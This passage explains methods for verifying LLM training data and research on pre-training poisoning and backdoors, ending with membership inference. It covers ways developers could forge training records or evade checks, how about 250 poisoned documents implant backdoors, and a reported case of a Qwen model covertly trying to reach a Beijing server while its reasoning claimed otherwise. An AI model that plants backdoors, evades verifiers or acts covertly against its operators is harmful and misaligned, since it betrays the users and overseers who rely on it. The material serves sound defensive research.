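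Developers can also forge training data. At each step, the forger works out which direction leads towards the finished weights, then makes small changes to innocent-looking examples until their gradient points that way. Putting genuine examples in a chosen order can have a similar effect. A verifier who re-runs these training segments will reproduce the recorded weights, because the doctored data does move the weights as recorded.

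A developer can also splice two runs together, reporting the early checkpoints of an honest run followed by the late checkpoints of a run that used secret data. The weights jump at the join, so the verifier knows where to look. To hide the jump, the developer can insert weighted averages of the two checkpoints on either side, so that the weights appear to move gradually from one run to the other.

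Jia and colleagues designed proof of learning mainly for settling disputes over who owns a model and for checking outsourced work. For these purposes, forging a record only has to take more computing than honest training. A developer with illegal data to hide might be willing to use more than that. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, which they call proof of training data. It requires that the developer could not, on any realistic budget, find a second dataset that would account for the same weights.

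### Why honest re-runs differ

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is necessary because computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions matters. In the common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different types of GPU add the same numbers in different orders, and the resulting differences accumulate during training.

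According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), a verifier's tolerance has to be larger than the error in an honest re-run but much smaller than the distance between separate runs with different random choices. A dishonest developer can exploit any differences that fall within the tolerance. Choi and colleagues warn that small changes to the weights could insert a backdoor without failing the check.

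*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a way to make re-runs match exactly. The developer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the intermediate results, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. If a number is so close to a rounding boundary that another GPU might round it the other way, the developer records which way it rounded the number. The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for an image model with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

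The larger of these is still more than 250 times smaller than Olmo 3 32B. Exact matching only stops the developer from hiding changes within the tolerance; it doesn't reduce the compute needed for re-runs.

### A random seed derived from the dataset

Choi and colleagues defend against several forgeries by taking the random choices away from the developer. Training programs generate their random numbers from an initial value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. The developer has to calculate the seed $s$ from the training documents $d_1,\ldots,d_n$:

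$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_n)\circ r\big)$$

$H$ is a hash function, and $\circ$ joins strings end to end. The developer may choose the 32-bit number $r$, which allows several runs on the same data. Public programs then turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the documents.

Changing one letter in one document produces a completely different seed, and so different starting weights and a different document order. The developer therefore has to settle on the dataset before it knows the starting weights, and can't choose ones near the finished weights. It also can't tailor a document to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches that document. The verifier needs only the documents' hashes to recalculate the seed.

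This method works only if the developer has all the data before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training text during training, so the method doesn't cover the last stage of a model like Olmo 3. Developers who receive data in large instalments can calculate a new seed for each instalment. But nobody can add such a seed to a model that has already been trained.

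### Testing for recently learned text

The verifier also needs a cheap way to tell whether the checkpoints are real. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly overfits to its latest data, which means that it predicts those documents better than similar ones it hasn't seen. They measure this for a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$ by

$$M(d,W)=\text{average error on held-out documents}-\text{error on }d$$

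The held-out documents are ones the developer didn't train on. In a genuine record, $M$ should rise sharply at the checkpoint just after the model trained on a document, then gradually decline as the model forgets it. Kuditipudi and colleagues later used the same kind of forgetting to trace a model's descendants.

To test this, Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the documents from each segment scored highest at the first checkpoint after that segment. The published Pythia checkpoints showed the same pattern, which was clearer in the larger models.

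The test detected the averaged checkpoints in a spliced record because training on the declared documents had not produced them. It also detected a spliced record without averaged checkpoints, because the late checkpoints showed no memorization of documents from before the splice.

Developers may also claim to have used more data than they did. Suppose the verifier ranks the held-out documents by how much $M$ changed during a segment, and 4% of the declared training documents fall into the range of the lowest tenth. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them would fall into that range. If the developer skipped a share $\kappa$ of the segment, then $0.10\,\kappa$ can be at most 0.04, and $\kappa$ at most 40%. This is only an upper limit, but a high one gives the verifier a reason to re-run the segment.

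Choi and colleagues needed only 1% of the documents for these tests, which used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run, not counting any re-runs.

### Why small additions escape

The memory test can't detect undeclared additions, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Only re-running training can confirm that a developer added data, so the verifier has to guess which part to re-run.

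Large additions of undeclared data can make the weights change more than usual. Choi and colleagues added data to one segment of their GPT-2 run, testing 5% extra text from GitHub and, separately, 50% extra text of the same kind as the rest. In both cases the weights moved noticeably further than usual during that segment, and a re-run confirmed that they didn't match the declared data.

But each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens. An attacker who added 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would increase the segment by only 0.05%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect inserted backdoors or small copyright violations. A developer could also hide a larger addition by leaving out the same amount of declared data, which would keep the total movement of the weights close to normal.

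The verifier also has to see the developer's data, code and checkpoints, which few companies would allow. It must own hardware that can repeat parts of the run, and few outsiders could afford that.

### Recording every step with Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses both problems with software that runs on the developer's own computers during training and adds an entry to a signed record at every step. Each entry contains hashes of the batch and of the optimizer state (the running information that many training algorithms keep about earlier gradients), along with fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. The software links each entry to the previous one by its hash, so nobody can edit an entry later without breaking the chain.

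Copying all the weights at every step would be too slow, so the software multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed, narrow matrix $Q$ and hashes the result, $\theta Q$. This projection replaces the many weights in each row with a few weighted sums, which act as the row's fingerprint. If a row had two weights and its fingerprint were their sum, raising one weight by 0.1 would change the fingerprint, but raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 would not. The real fingerprint uses $l$ different sums for each row, so a cheat has to alter at least $l+1$ weights in the row, in exactly the right proportions, to leave it unchanged.

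Once the software has recorded the batch and both fingerprints, it uses a hash of the record to decide at random whether to replay the step. In the tests, it replayed 1% of steps. The developer can't predict which steps will be replayed and finds out too late to change the entry. To replay a step, the software restores the earlier weights and optimizer state, applies the declared training procedure to the declared batch and compares the result with the entry.

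All replays take place during training, on the developer's hardware. The verifier needs only the record, the starting weights and the finished model, and can check the record on a single processor core without seeing the training code.

Outsiders can also search the record for particular texts. The software stores a hash of every sequence of a fixed number of consecutive tokens in each batch, and anyone with a copy of a text can calculate the same hashes and look for them. A benchmark's creator can use an inclusion query to find out whether the training data contained a test question. Outsiders can use an exclusion query to check a developer's claim that it kept a text out. These searches find only exact wording, so they would miss a paraphrased test question. They also cover only declared data, while the random replays provide evidence against the use of undeclared data.

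### The odds of catching an undeclared step

Suppose the software replays each step with probability $p$, and $k$ of the steps used undeclared data. The chance that it skips one of these steps is $1-p$, so the chance that it skips all of them is $(1-p)^k$. It therefore catches at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Share of steps replayed | 1 undeclared step | 25 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
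| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 22% |
| 1% | 1% | 22% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 93% | almost 100% |

A developer who added one poisoned document to each of 250 steps would probably be caught at the 1% setting. But 250 documents of 1,000 tokens fill only a twentieth of a 5-million-token batch, so the developer could put them all into a single step and face a 1% risk of being caught. This doesn't establish whether the model would learn a backdoor from one step. In their experiments, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch.

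They also argue that, at the 1% setting, someone cheating would need about 100 complete training runs to get one past the checks. According to the formula, that figure is correct for about 460 undeclared steps. With a single undeclared step, 99 out of 100 runs would pass.

$k$ counts entries in the record that don't follow the declared procedure, and Berghoff's warning about hidden steps applies here too. A developer might run thousands of undeclared gradient steps between the "before" and "after" fingerprints of one entry, and the formula would count them as one. A long pause might look suspicious if the developer streams the record to a public website, as Liu and Sharma intend, but their mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on timing.

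The formula also assumes that a replay always exposes a false step. Ordinary training on undeclared data would normally change the optimizer state, which the replay compares in full. But a developer could edit the weights directly without changing the optimizer state or the fingerprint. The replay would then rely on comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the edit changed only 42 of a model's 2 billion weights, the chance of catching it would be about one in 5 billion. The bound that Liu and Sharma prove covers this worst case, so it is much weaker than the simple formula.

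It is unclear whether anyone could make a useful edit of this kind. Liu and Sharma tried on a model with 100 million weights, altering its predictions on chosen passages while keeping the fingerprint as close as possible to the original. The software still detected every altered model they report. This is encouraging, but they tested one type of attack on a small model.

### Tests, overhead and the component that nobody may forge

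Liu and Sharma tested the software on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At the 1% setting, it detected added, removed and substituted data about as often as the theory predicts. For comparison, Liu and Sharma also ran Choi and colleagues' memory test, which didn't reliably detect additions.

For a model with 2.02 billion weights split across two GPUs, the software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. If the same 19% applied to the $2.75 million Olmo 3 run, it would add about $520,000, but nobody has shown that it would apply. Liu and Sharma measured the overhead over 100 million tokens, whereas the Olmo 3 run used trillions of tokens and up to 1,024 GPUs.

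The developer controls the computers that run the software, so it could try to write a false record. To prevent this, Liu and Sharma rely on a component with deliberately scrambled code that holds the secret signing keys. They assume that the developer can't extract the keys, copy the component's behaviour or modify the component without invalidating the record. If this assumption fails, the developer can sign any entries it likes, and the replay probabilities no longer matter.

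The component hasn't had a professional security audit. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent based on the model Kimi K3 and told it to produce a convincing false record. The agent worked for eight hours and failed. They don't claim that this shows the component is secure, and a determined company would have months and human experts. A cryptographic proof could replace the scrambled code, but it would require much more computation.

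A developer could also hide data outside the batches. The training program's code could contain documents, so the software measures the size of the compiled program. The starting weights could also carry information, and Liu and Sharma make no guarantee about them. A record of fine-tuning therefore covers only the fine-tuning, not any backdoor in the base model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

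Cryptography can remove the need to trust either a sample or a hidden component. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince a verifier that it carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing secret inputs such as the training data. The developer translates every operation into polynomial equations, commits to all the numbers and proves that they satisfy the equations at random points. A false calculation would almost certainly fail this check, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points.

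When applied to training, such a proof covers the prediction, the gradient and the weight update in every step, so one undeclared step would make it fail. The method keeps data and weights private, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that it doesn't hide the training procedure, which the verifier needs to know. Some earlier systems saved work by proving only a random sample of steps, so the odds in the table above apply to them.

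Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) presented *zkDL* as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. According to Liu and Sharma, it needs less than a second per update for 10 million weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that another system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image model with 10.1 million weights. Image models like VGG-11 apply each weight at many positions in a picture, so there is more arithmetic to prove per weight, which may explain part of the difference.

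At Kaizen's speed, proving 1.1 million training steps one after another would take about 31 years, even for a model about 3,000 times smaller than Olmo 3 32B. Verification is much faster, at 130 milliseconds, and the proof is only 1.63 megabytes.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the natural place to start. In many kinds of fine-tuning, the developer leaves the base model unchanged and trains only a small set of additional weights, so there is less to prove. Developers can also combine the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for the whole run. But the certificate, like a Training Witnesses record, would contain no information about the data used to train the base model.

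### Proving a result instead of the training

Some systems avoid this computation by proving something other than how the model was trained. zkLLMPoT, despite its name, which stands for "zero knowledge proof of training", proves how well a model predicts test passages. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the passages, then calculates the model's score and proves that it is correct. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't train the model on the auditor's passages first.

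Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The number of training steps doesn't affect the time, because the proof covers only the finished model. The researchers timed the individual operations on artificial data and added up the results, rather than timing a complete proof.

This kind of proof would be useful to a hospital that wants evidence of a secret model's accuracy on medical text. But it can't rule out undeclared training data, because two models with different training histories can get the same score. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of provenance or safety.

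Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) try to link a model to its data without proving each training step. In *ZKPROV*, an authority such as a hospital signs information about a dataset, and the developer creates a proof that binds this dataset to commitments to the model's weights. The paper describes the result as a statistical guarantee that the model couldn't have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. Even if the guarantee holds, it doesn't rule out training on other data as well.

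### Training on attested hardware

A developer could also train the model on processors that produce a signed record of the program they run. Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and from the computer's owner. The chip hashes the program while loading it, then signs a statement of the hash, called an attestation, with a key that the manufacturer built in.

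For a training run, the program could output hashes of the starting weights, the data and the finished weights. The verifier would check the chip's signature and compare the hashes with the published files. This would cover every step without any proof of the arithmetic, so a developer couldn't add a single undeclared batch and hope to escape detection. A developer could also run the Training Witnesses component inside such an environment, so that the verifier would have to trust a chip instead of scrambled code.

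The verifier must then trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip properly and kept its keys secret. Namazi and colleagues object to relying on a central authority in this way. They also point to side-channel attacks, in which someone learns a chip's secrets by observing, for example, how long its operations take. If the developer obtained a signing key, it could attest to a training run that never took place. The developer also has an unusually good opportunity to tamper with the chips physically, because they are in its own building.

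The verifier also has to inspect the training program. A valid attestation shows which program ran, so a program with a hidden instruction to download extra data would still get one. A large training run uses many processors that constantly exchange results, so the attestation has to cover all of them and the connections between them.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much attested hardware would slow down the pre-training of a large language model, so it isn't yet possible to say whether its overhead would be higher or lower than the 19% of Training Witnesses. In either case, the developer has to decide before training starts, because a chip can't attest to a run it didn't carry out.

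### Poisoned documents in the declared data

All these methods are meant to catch a developer who lies about the training data. They offer no protection against a poisoned document that the developer has declared.

Suppose an attacker plants a page on a website, and an honest developer downloads it and includes it in the published dataset. The page's hash is in the commitment and helps determine the random seed. The model briefly overfits to the page, as expected for data it was trained on. If Training Witnesses replays the step, it gets the same weights, because the poisoned page was in the declared batch. A zero-knowledge proof of the step is still valid, and a trusted chip still signs the result.

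A trusted computer can confirm that a program fetched data from a particular website, but not that the data is correct, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains.

Berghoff makes the same point about training records and concludes that developers still have to examine the data itself. Checking it by hand is unrealistic for most datasets, and he considered the automatic detection methods available in 2020 too unreliable against sophisticated attacks. The proofs still make a later investigation easier. If someone identifies a poisoned page years after the model's release, a complete record shows which training steps used it, and the developer can't quietly remove the page from the dataset.

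## What injected pre-training data does to a model

A complete training record can show that a poisoned page was in the data, but not what the model learned from it. To find that out, researchers have to poison training data and compare the resulting models with clean ones. Pre-training is expensive, so in most earlier experiments researchers poisoned finished models through fine-tuning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pre-training data itself and checked whether the effects survived instruction tuning.

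### Poisoning as a percentage of the data

They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, and let an imaginary attacker supply 0.1% of the tokens. They then tuned the models on example answers, followed by pairs of better and worse answers. Each model had poisoned documents aimed at one of four effects:

| Intended effect | Needs a trigger? | Result after instruction tuning |
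|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of replies were gibberish |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Models with more than 1 billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe replies |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

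The first, second and fourth effects therefore lasted. Safety training seems to have overwritten the third, although the trigger still often made those models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to answer harmful requests coherently.

The fourth effect applies to anyone who asks about the subject, so it isn't a backdoor. One model, for example, claimed that California is larger than Texas. The researchers counted a success whenever the model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative, so even a small difference was enough.

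They also tried smaller amounts of poisoned data, but only for the gibberish effect. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000, but not at 0.0001%.

If an attacker always needed to inject the same percentage of the training data, larger datasets would offer some protection, because the attacker would need more text. For Olmo 3's mix, 0.1% would be 6 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues still considered this share practical, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data used for the original OLMo models. If an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, as Carlini and colleagues estimated, the altered text would make up nearly 0.3% of that data, though they expected a real attacker to achieve much less.

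The experiment also couldn't show whether the percentage of poisoned text mattered or the total amount. All the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage always meant the same amount.

### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data, giving eight combinations of model size and data amount. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each setup with three random seeds, for 72 models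 in total.

The intended effect was again gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, they used perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model gave the tokens a typical probability of 1 in 100. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had become noticeably worse.

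The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest standard ones, yet the attack needed no more poisoned documents to work on them. Models of different sizes also learned the behaviour at similar points in training, especially with 500 poisoned documents.

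The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}=\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the model with 600 million weights. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest dataset would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

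The two studies agree more closely when the injected data is counted in tokens rather than as a percentage of the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 1 million tokens (0.001% of the data) worked, while 100,000 tokens (0.0001%) had no clear effect. In the later experiment, 420,000 tokens worked and 168,000 did not. The comparison is rough because the documents differed in length and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after instruction tuning.

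Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text. The trigger's rarity probably helps too. Ordinary documents almost never contain it, so training on them does little to correct the response.

### Other behaviours and other mixtures

Souly and colleagues also tested whether poisoned documents could teach a model a more specific behaviour than writing gibberish. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B from checkpoints, using poisoned documents to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Over 300 training steps, they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on.

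Packing many poisoned documents into one batch made each document less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs several successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. When they used batches of only poisoned documents, the backdoor worked well after four batches, whether the checkpoint came from a quarter of the way through pre-training, halfway through or near the end.

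The random replays in Training Witnesses could miss a backdoor. A dishonest developer might not manage to create one in a single undeclared step, but four steps could be enough. If the software replayed 1% of steps, it would have only about a 4% chance of catching at least one of the four.

Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples to plant a backdoor that made it switch to German. The backdoor reached an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three sizes. The training settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning rate (the size of each gradient step) cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

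### How long the effect lasts

Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. Its success rate was close to 100% when the poisoning stopped and fell slowly over at least 1,700 clean steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned documents into the earlier batches, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. Pythia's full pre-training took 143,000 steps, so 1,700 is a short test of persistence.

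Instruction tuning can have a much stronger effect. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples lowered the rate below 30% but didn't remove the backdoor completely.

This test favoured the defender, however, because the researchers knew the unwanted behaviour was answering in German and could train the model to do the opposite. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose training examples this way.

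That may also explain part of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results. Their safety training taught models to refuse harmful requests, and the backdoor for complying with them disappeared. The backdoor for writing gibberish after an obscure phrase survived, and nothing in ordinary instruction tuning specifically teaches a model not to do that.

But safety training doesn't always remove even the behaviour it targets. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show whether backdoors from pre-training would also survive.

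Users may also remove a backdoor by accident when they fine-tune a model. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of a fine-tuning run on Llama 3.1 8B, training on another 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate nearly to zero. Many people fine-tune on far fewer examples than that, and someone who only compresses a model adds no clean training.

### What ordinary tests show

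Without the trigger, the models that Zhang and colleagues had trained to produce gibberish wrote text with the same perplexity as clean models. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoored Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean model's on every benchmark, higher on some and lower on others. A company comparing these scores would have no reason to suspect the backdoored model.

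A phrase similar to the trigger may also set off a backdoor, which could help testers find it. Souly and colleagues found that, immediately after heavy poisoning, some similar phrases also made Pythia switch to German. Further clean training soon corrected most of these mistakes, but the response to the real trigger faded more slowly, so for a while the additional training made the backdoor harder to find.

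### From laboratory backdoors to real models

Neither study demonstrated a complete attack on a commercial model. Souly and colleagues inserted the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas an attacker would need the developer to collect the documents and keep them after filtering and deduplication. Gibberish is also relatively easy to filter out. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary English in their documents for leaking prompts or changing beliefs. They expect most filters to miss these documents but didn't test this.

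It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to teach a complicated behaviour, such as a programming agent writing safe code for most customers but inserting a subtle flaw for one. Souly and colleagues say that the number of documents might grow with the complexity of the behaviour, and mention harmful actions by agents as a subject for future work.

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion weights, far fewer than many current models, and was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, compared with 172 for Olmo 3 32B. We can't infer from these experiments alone that 250 documents would be enough for Olmo 3. If they were, they would make up less than 0.00001% of its pre-training data. The models with 600 million and 2 billion weights that were trained on twice the usual amount of data give some support for the extrapolation, but only up to about 40 tokens per weight.

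### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The poisoned documents in these experiments contained examples of the behaviour they taught. But in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to the trait. In one experiment, they made a "teacher" model favour owls, had it generate lists of numbers and trained a "student" model on those lists. The student then favoured owls too, although the lists contained nothing about animals. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student shared a base model.

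A simplified calculation shows why the shared base model matters. Suppose both models start from weights $w_0$, and someone changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$ to give it the trait. For a given input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how each weight affects the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

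$$\Delta w=\eta\,J^\top J\delta$$

where $\eta$ again sets the size of the step. The following product shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

$$\delta^\top\Delta w=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

It can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. So training on numbers can move the student towards the weights that make the teacher favour owls. The calculation doesn't apply if the two models started from different weights, because the same change in weights can have completely different effects in each. It also covers only one small step of simplified training, and doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire a particular trait.

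Reading generated training data is therefore not enough to check it. A filter that removed every mention of owls would have left the lists unchanged. The developer also needs to know which model wrote the text and whether that model shares a base model with the one being trained. If the weights of both are available, comparing them can show whether they share a base.

DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen should be less exposed to this effect than a Qwen model trained on text from another Qwen derivative, because DeepSeek didn't build R1 on Qwen. The distilled model can still learn anything R1's answers openly express.

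A model at the start of pre-training has random weights and shares no base model with other models. The risk should therefore be greater in mid-training and fine-tuning, especially when a developer uses text from other models descended from the same base model.

### Contributors and people who alter released weights

A data contributor who wants to plant a backdoor controls only a few documents and doesn't know whether the developer will keep them, when the model will be trained on them or how later training will affect the backdoor. If the attack works, though, the backdoor ends up in the developer's release and the models derived from it.

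An attacker who alters a released model has a much easier task, because they can choose all the fine-tuning data, test the result and start again if it doesn't work. But the altered copy affects only the people who use it or its descendants, and investigators can compare its weights with the original's.

The best-known public demonstrations of 2026 were of this second kind. In July, Digital Trends reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had poisoned an open-weight model by fine-tuning it. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on another person's computer. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. She found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

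Her ten examples can't be compared directly with the 250 documents in pre-training, because she controlled the fine-tuning and her model could already write code when she started.

ProjectDiscovery's backdoored Qwen model, which leaked a project's credentials, also began as a finished model, as did the one altered by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe. According to Help Net Security, they changed a built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned, and in a separate test they confined a backdoor to this memory in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. These demonstrations show what someone can do to a model after its release, but they don't show that an outsider could do the same by publishing web pages.

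### Confirmed and suspected cases

The clearest confirmed pre-training backdoors are ones that researchers created. Zhang and colleagues planned to publish 105 checkpoints from their experiments, and proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in large models to learn how well they persist.

No security backdoor of any kind had been publicly documented in a major Chinese model by August 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Viola Zhou for Rest of World. US officials have singled out these models as a backdoor risk. The lack of documented cases is limited reassurance, because a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests.

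A suspected case followed in October. The Canadian company Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, although its written reasoning indicated that it would not. Cohere's test environment blocked the attempt. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports such behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, a service handling 10 million actions a week could still have up to 100 attempts.

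Cohere couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers favoured the second explanation, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Alibaba had probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if many of those tasks involved storing files on the company's own servers, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere.

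Cohere also gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it write the rest. Some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba servers in China. Critics objected that the method steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred unprompted. The completions suggest that the model had learned the addresses, but they don't show why the addresses were in its training data. Alibaba's records of the practice tasks would be much better evidence of that.

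## Searching for particular documents in the model and in the corpus

Cohere could observe how Qwen3.8-Flash-Next behaved, but it couldn't look up the training documents that caused this behaviour, because only Alibaba has them. An outsider without the training data can test whether the model seems to have trained on a suspicious document. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, anyone can search the training text, but working out which documents caused a particular behaviour is harder.

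### Membership inference

Training on a text lowers the model's error on it, and membership inference looks for this reduction. The investigator first runs the document through the model and calculates the loss $L$, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. As in the training-order test, the investigator corrects for texts that any model finds easy to predict, here by subtracting the loss of a reference model that probably didn't train on the document:

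$$s(x)=L(x;M)-L(x;M_{\text{ref}})$$

Finally, the investigator compares the score with a threshold. Suppose the beekeeper's guide to treating mites has a loss of 2.31 under the suspect model and 2.45 under the reference model, for a score of −0.14. If the investigator sets the threshold at −0.20 because 1% of texts known to be outside the training data score below it, the guide doesn't count as detected.

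Other versions don't use a reference model. Some adjust for how well the text compresses or compare it with slightly altered copies. Another averages the log-probabilities of only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five such tests on the Pythia models. They measured AUC, the probability that a random document from the training data gets a stronger score than a random document from outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. On all the sources combined, the best test reached 0.558 on the model with 12 billion weights. No test exceeded 0.6 on any single source except code from GitHub, where the best result was 0.717.

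One reason is that developers usually train on most documents only about once, among hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Another is that documents outside the training data often share text with documents inside it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the excluded Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data. For excluded medical papers, the figure was 41%.

The tests can also miss a document when the model trained on a slightly different version of it. When Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in documents that the model had trained on, the tests classified the altered copies as excluded, often more confidently than documents that really were excluded. If a developer trained a model on the shop's version of the beekeeper's guide, a test of her original could therefore be negative.

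### A stronger test with 128 reference models

These results could mean that the tests were poor or that the traces were too faint for any test to detect. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights each (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025).

For each attack, they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of the same pool of texts. Any given text was therefore in the training data of about 64 reference models and missing from that of the other 64. The researchers fitted one bell curve to the losses of the models that had trained on the text and another to the losses of those that hadn't, and checked which curve better explained the loss of the model under attack:

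$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}\big(L(x;M)\big)}{p_{\text{out}}\big(L(x;M)\big)}$$

For example, suppose the losses average 2.90 with the text and 3.00 without it, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.10. A loss of 2.88 is then about twice as likely if the model trained on the text as if it didn't.

Even this test never reached an AUC of 0.7 on models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. Its best AUC was 0.699, on a model with 85 million weights, and its AUC on the largest model was only 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by just 0.2%. Repeating the training data raised it much more, from 0.620 after one pass to 0.744 after two passes through half as much data, on a model with 44 million weights.

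In another trial, Hayes and colleagues picked the 1,000 texts with the strongest scores from a pool in which half the texts had been in the training data. Of the 1,000, 713 had been in the training data, so being among the strongest scores raised the odds that a text had been used in training from 1:1 to about 2.5:1. If only one in 100 suspect documents had been in the training data, evidence of the same strength would raise the probability from 1% to about 2.4%.

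The model couldn't reproduce these 713 texts either. Even for the easiest, an investigator would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the passage. A model's failure to reproduce a document is therefore very weak evidence that the document wasn't in its training data.

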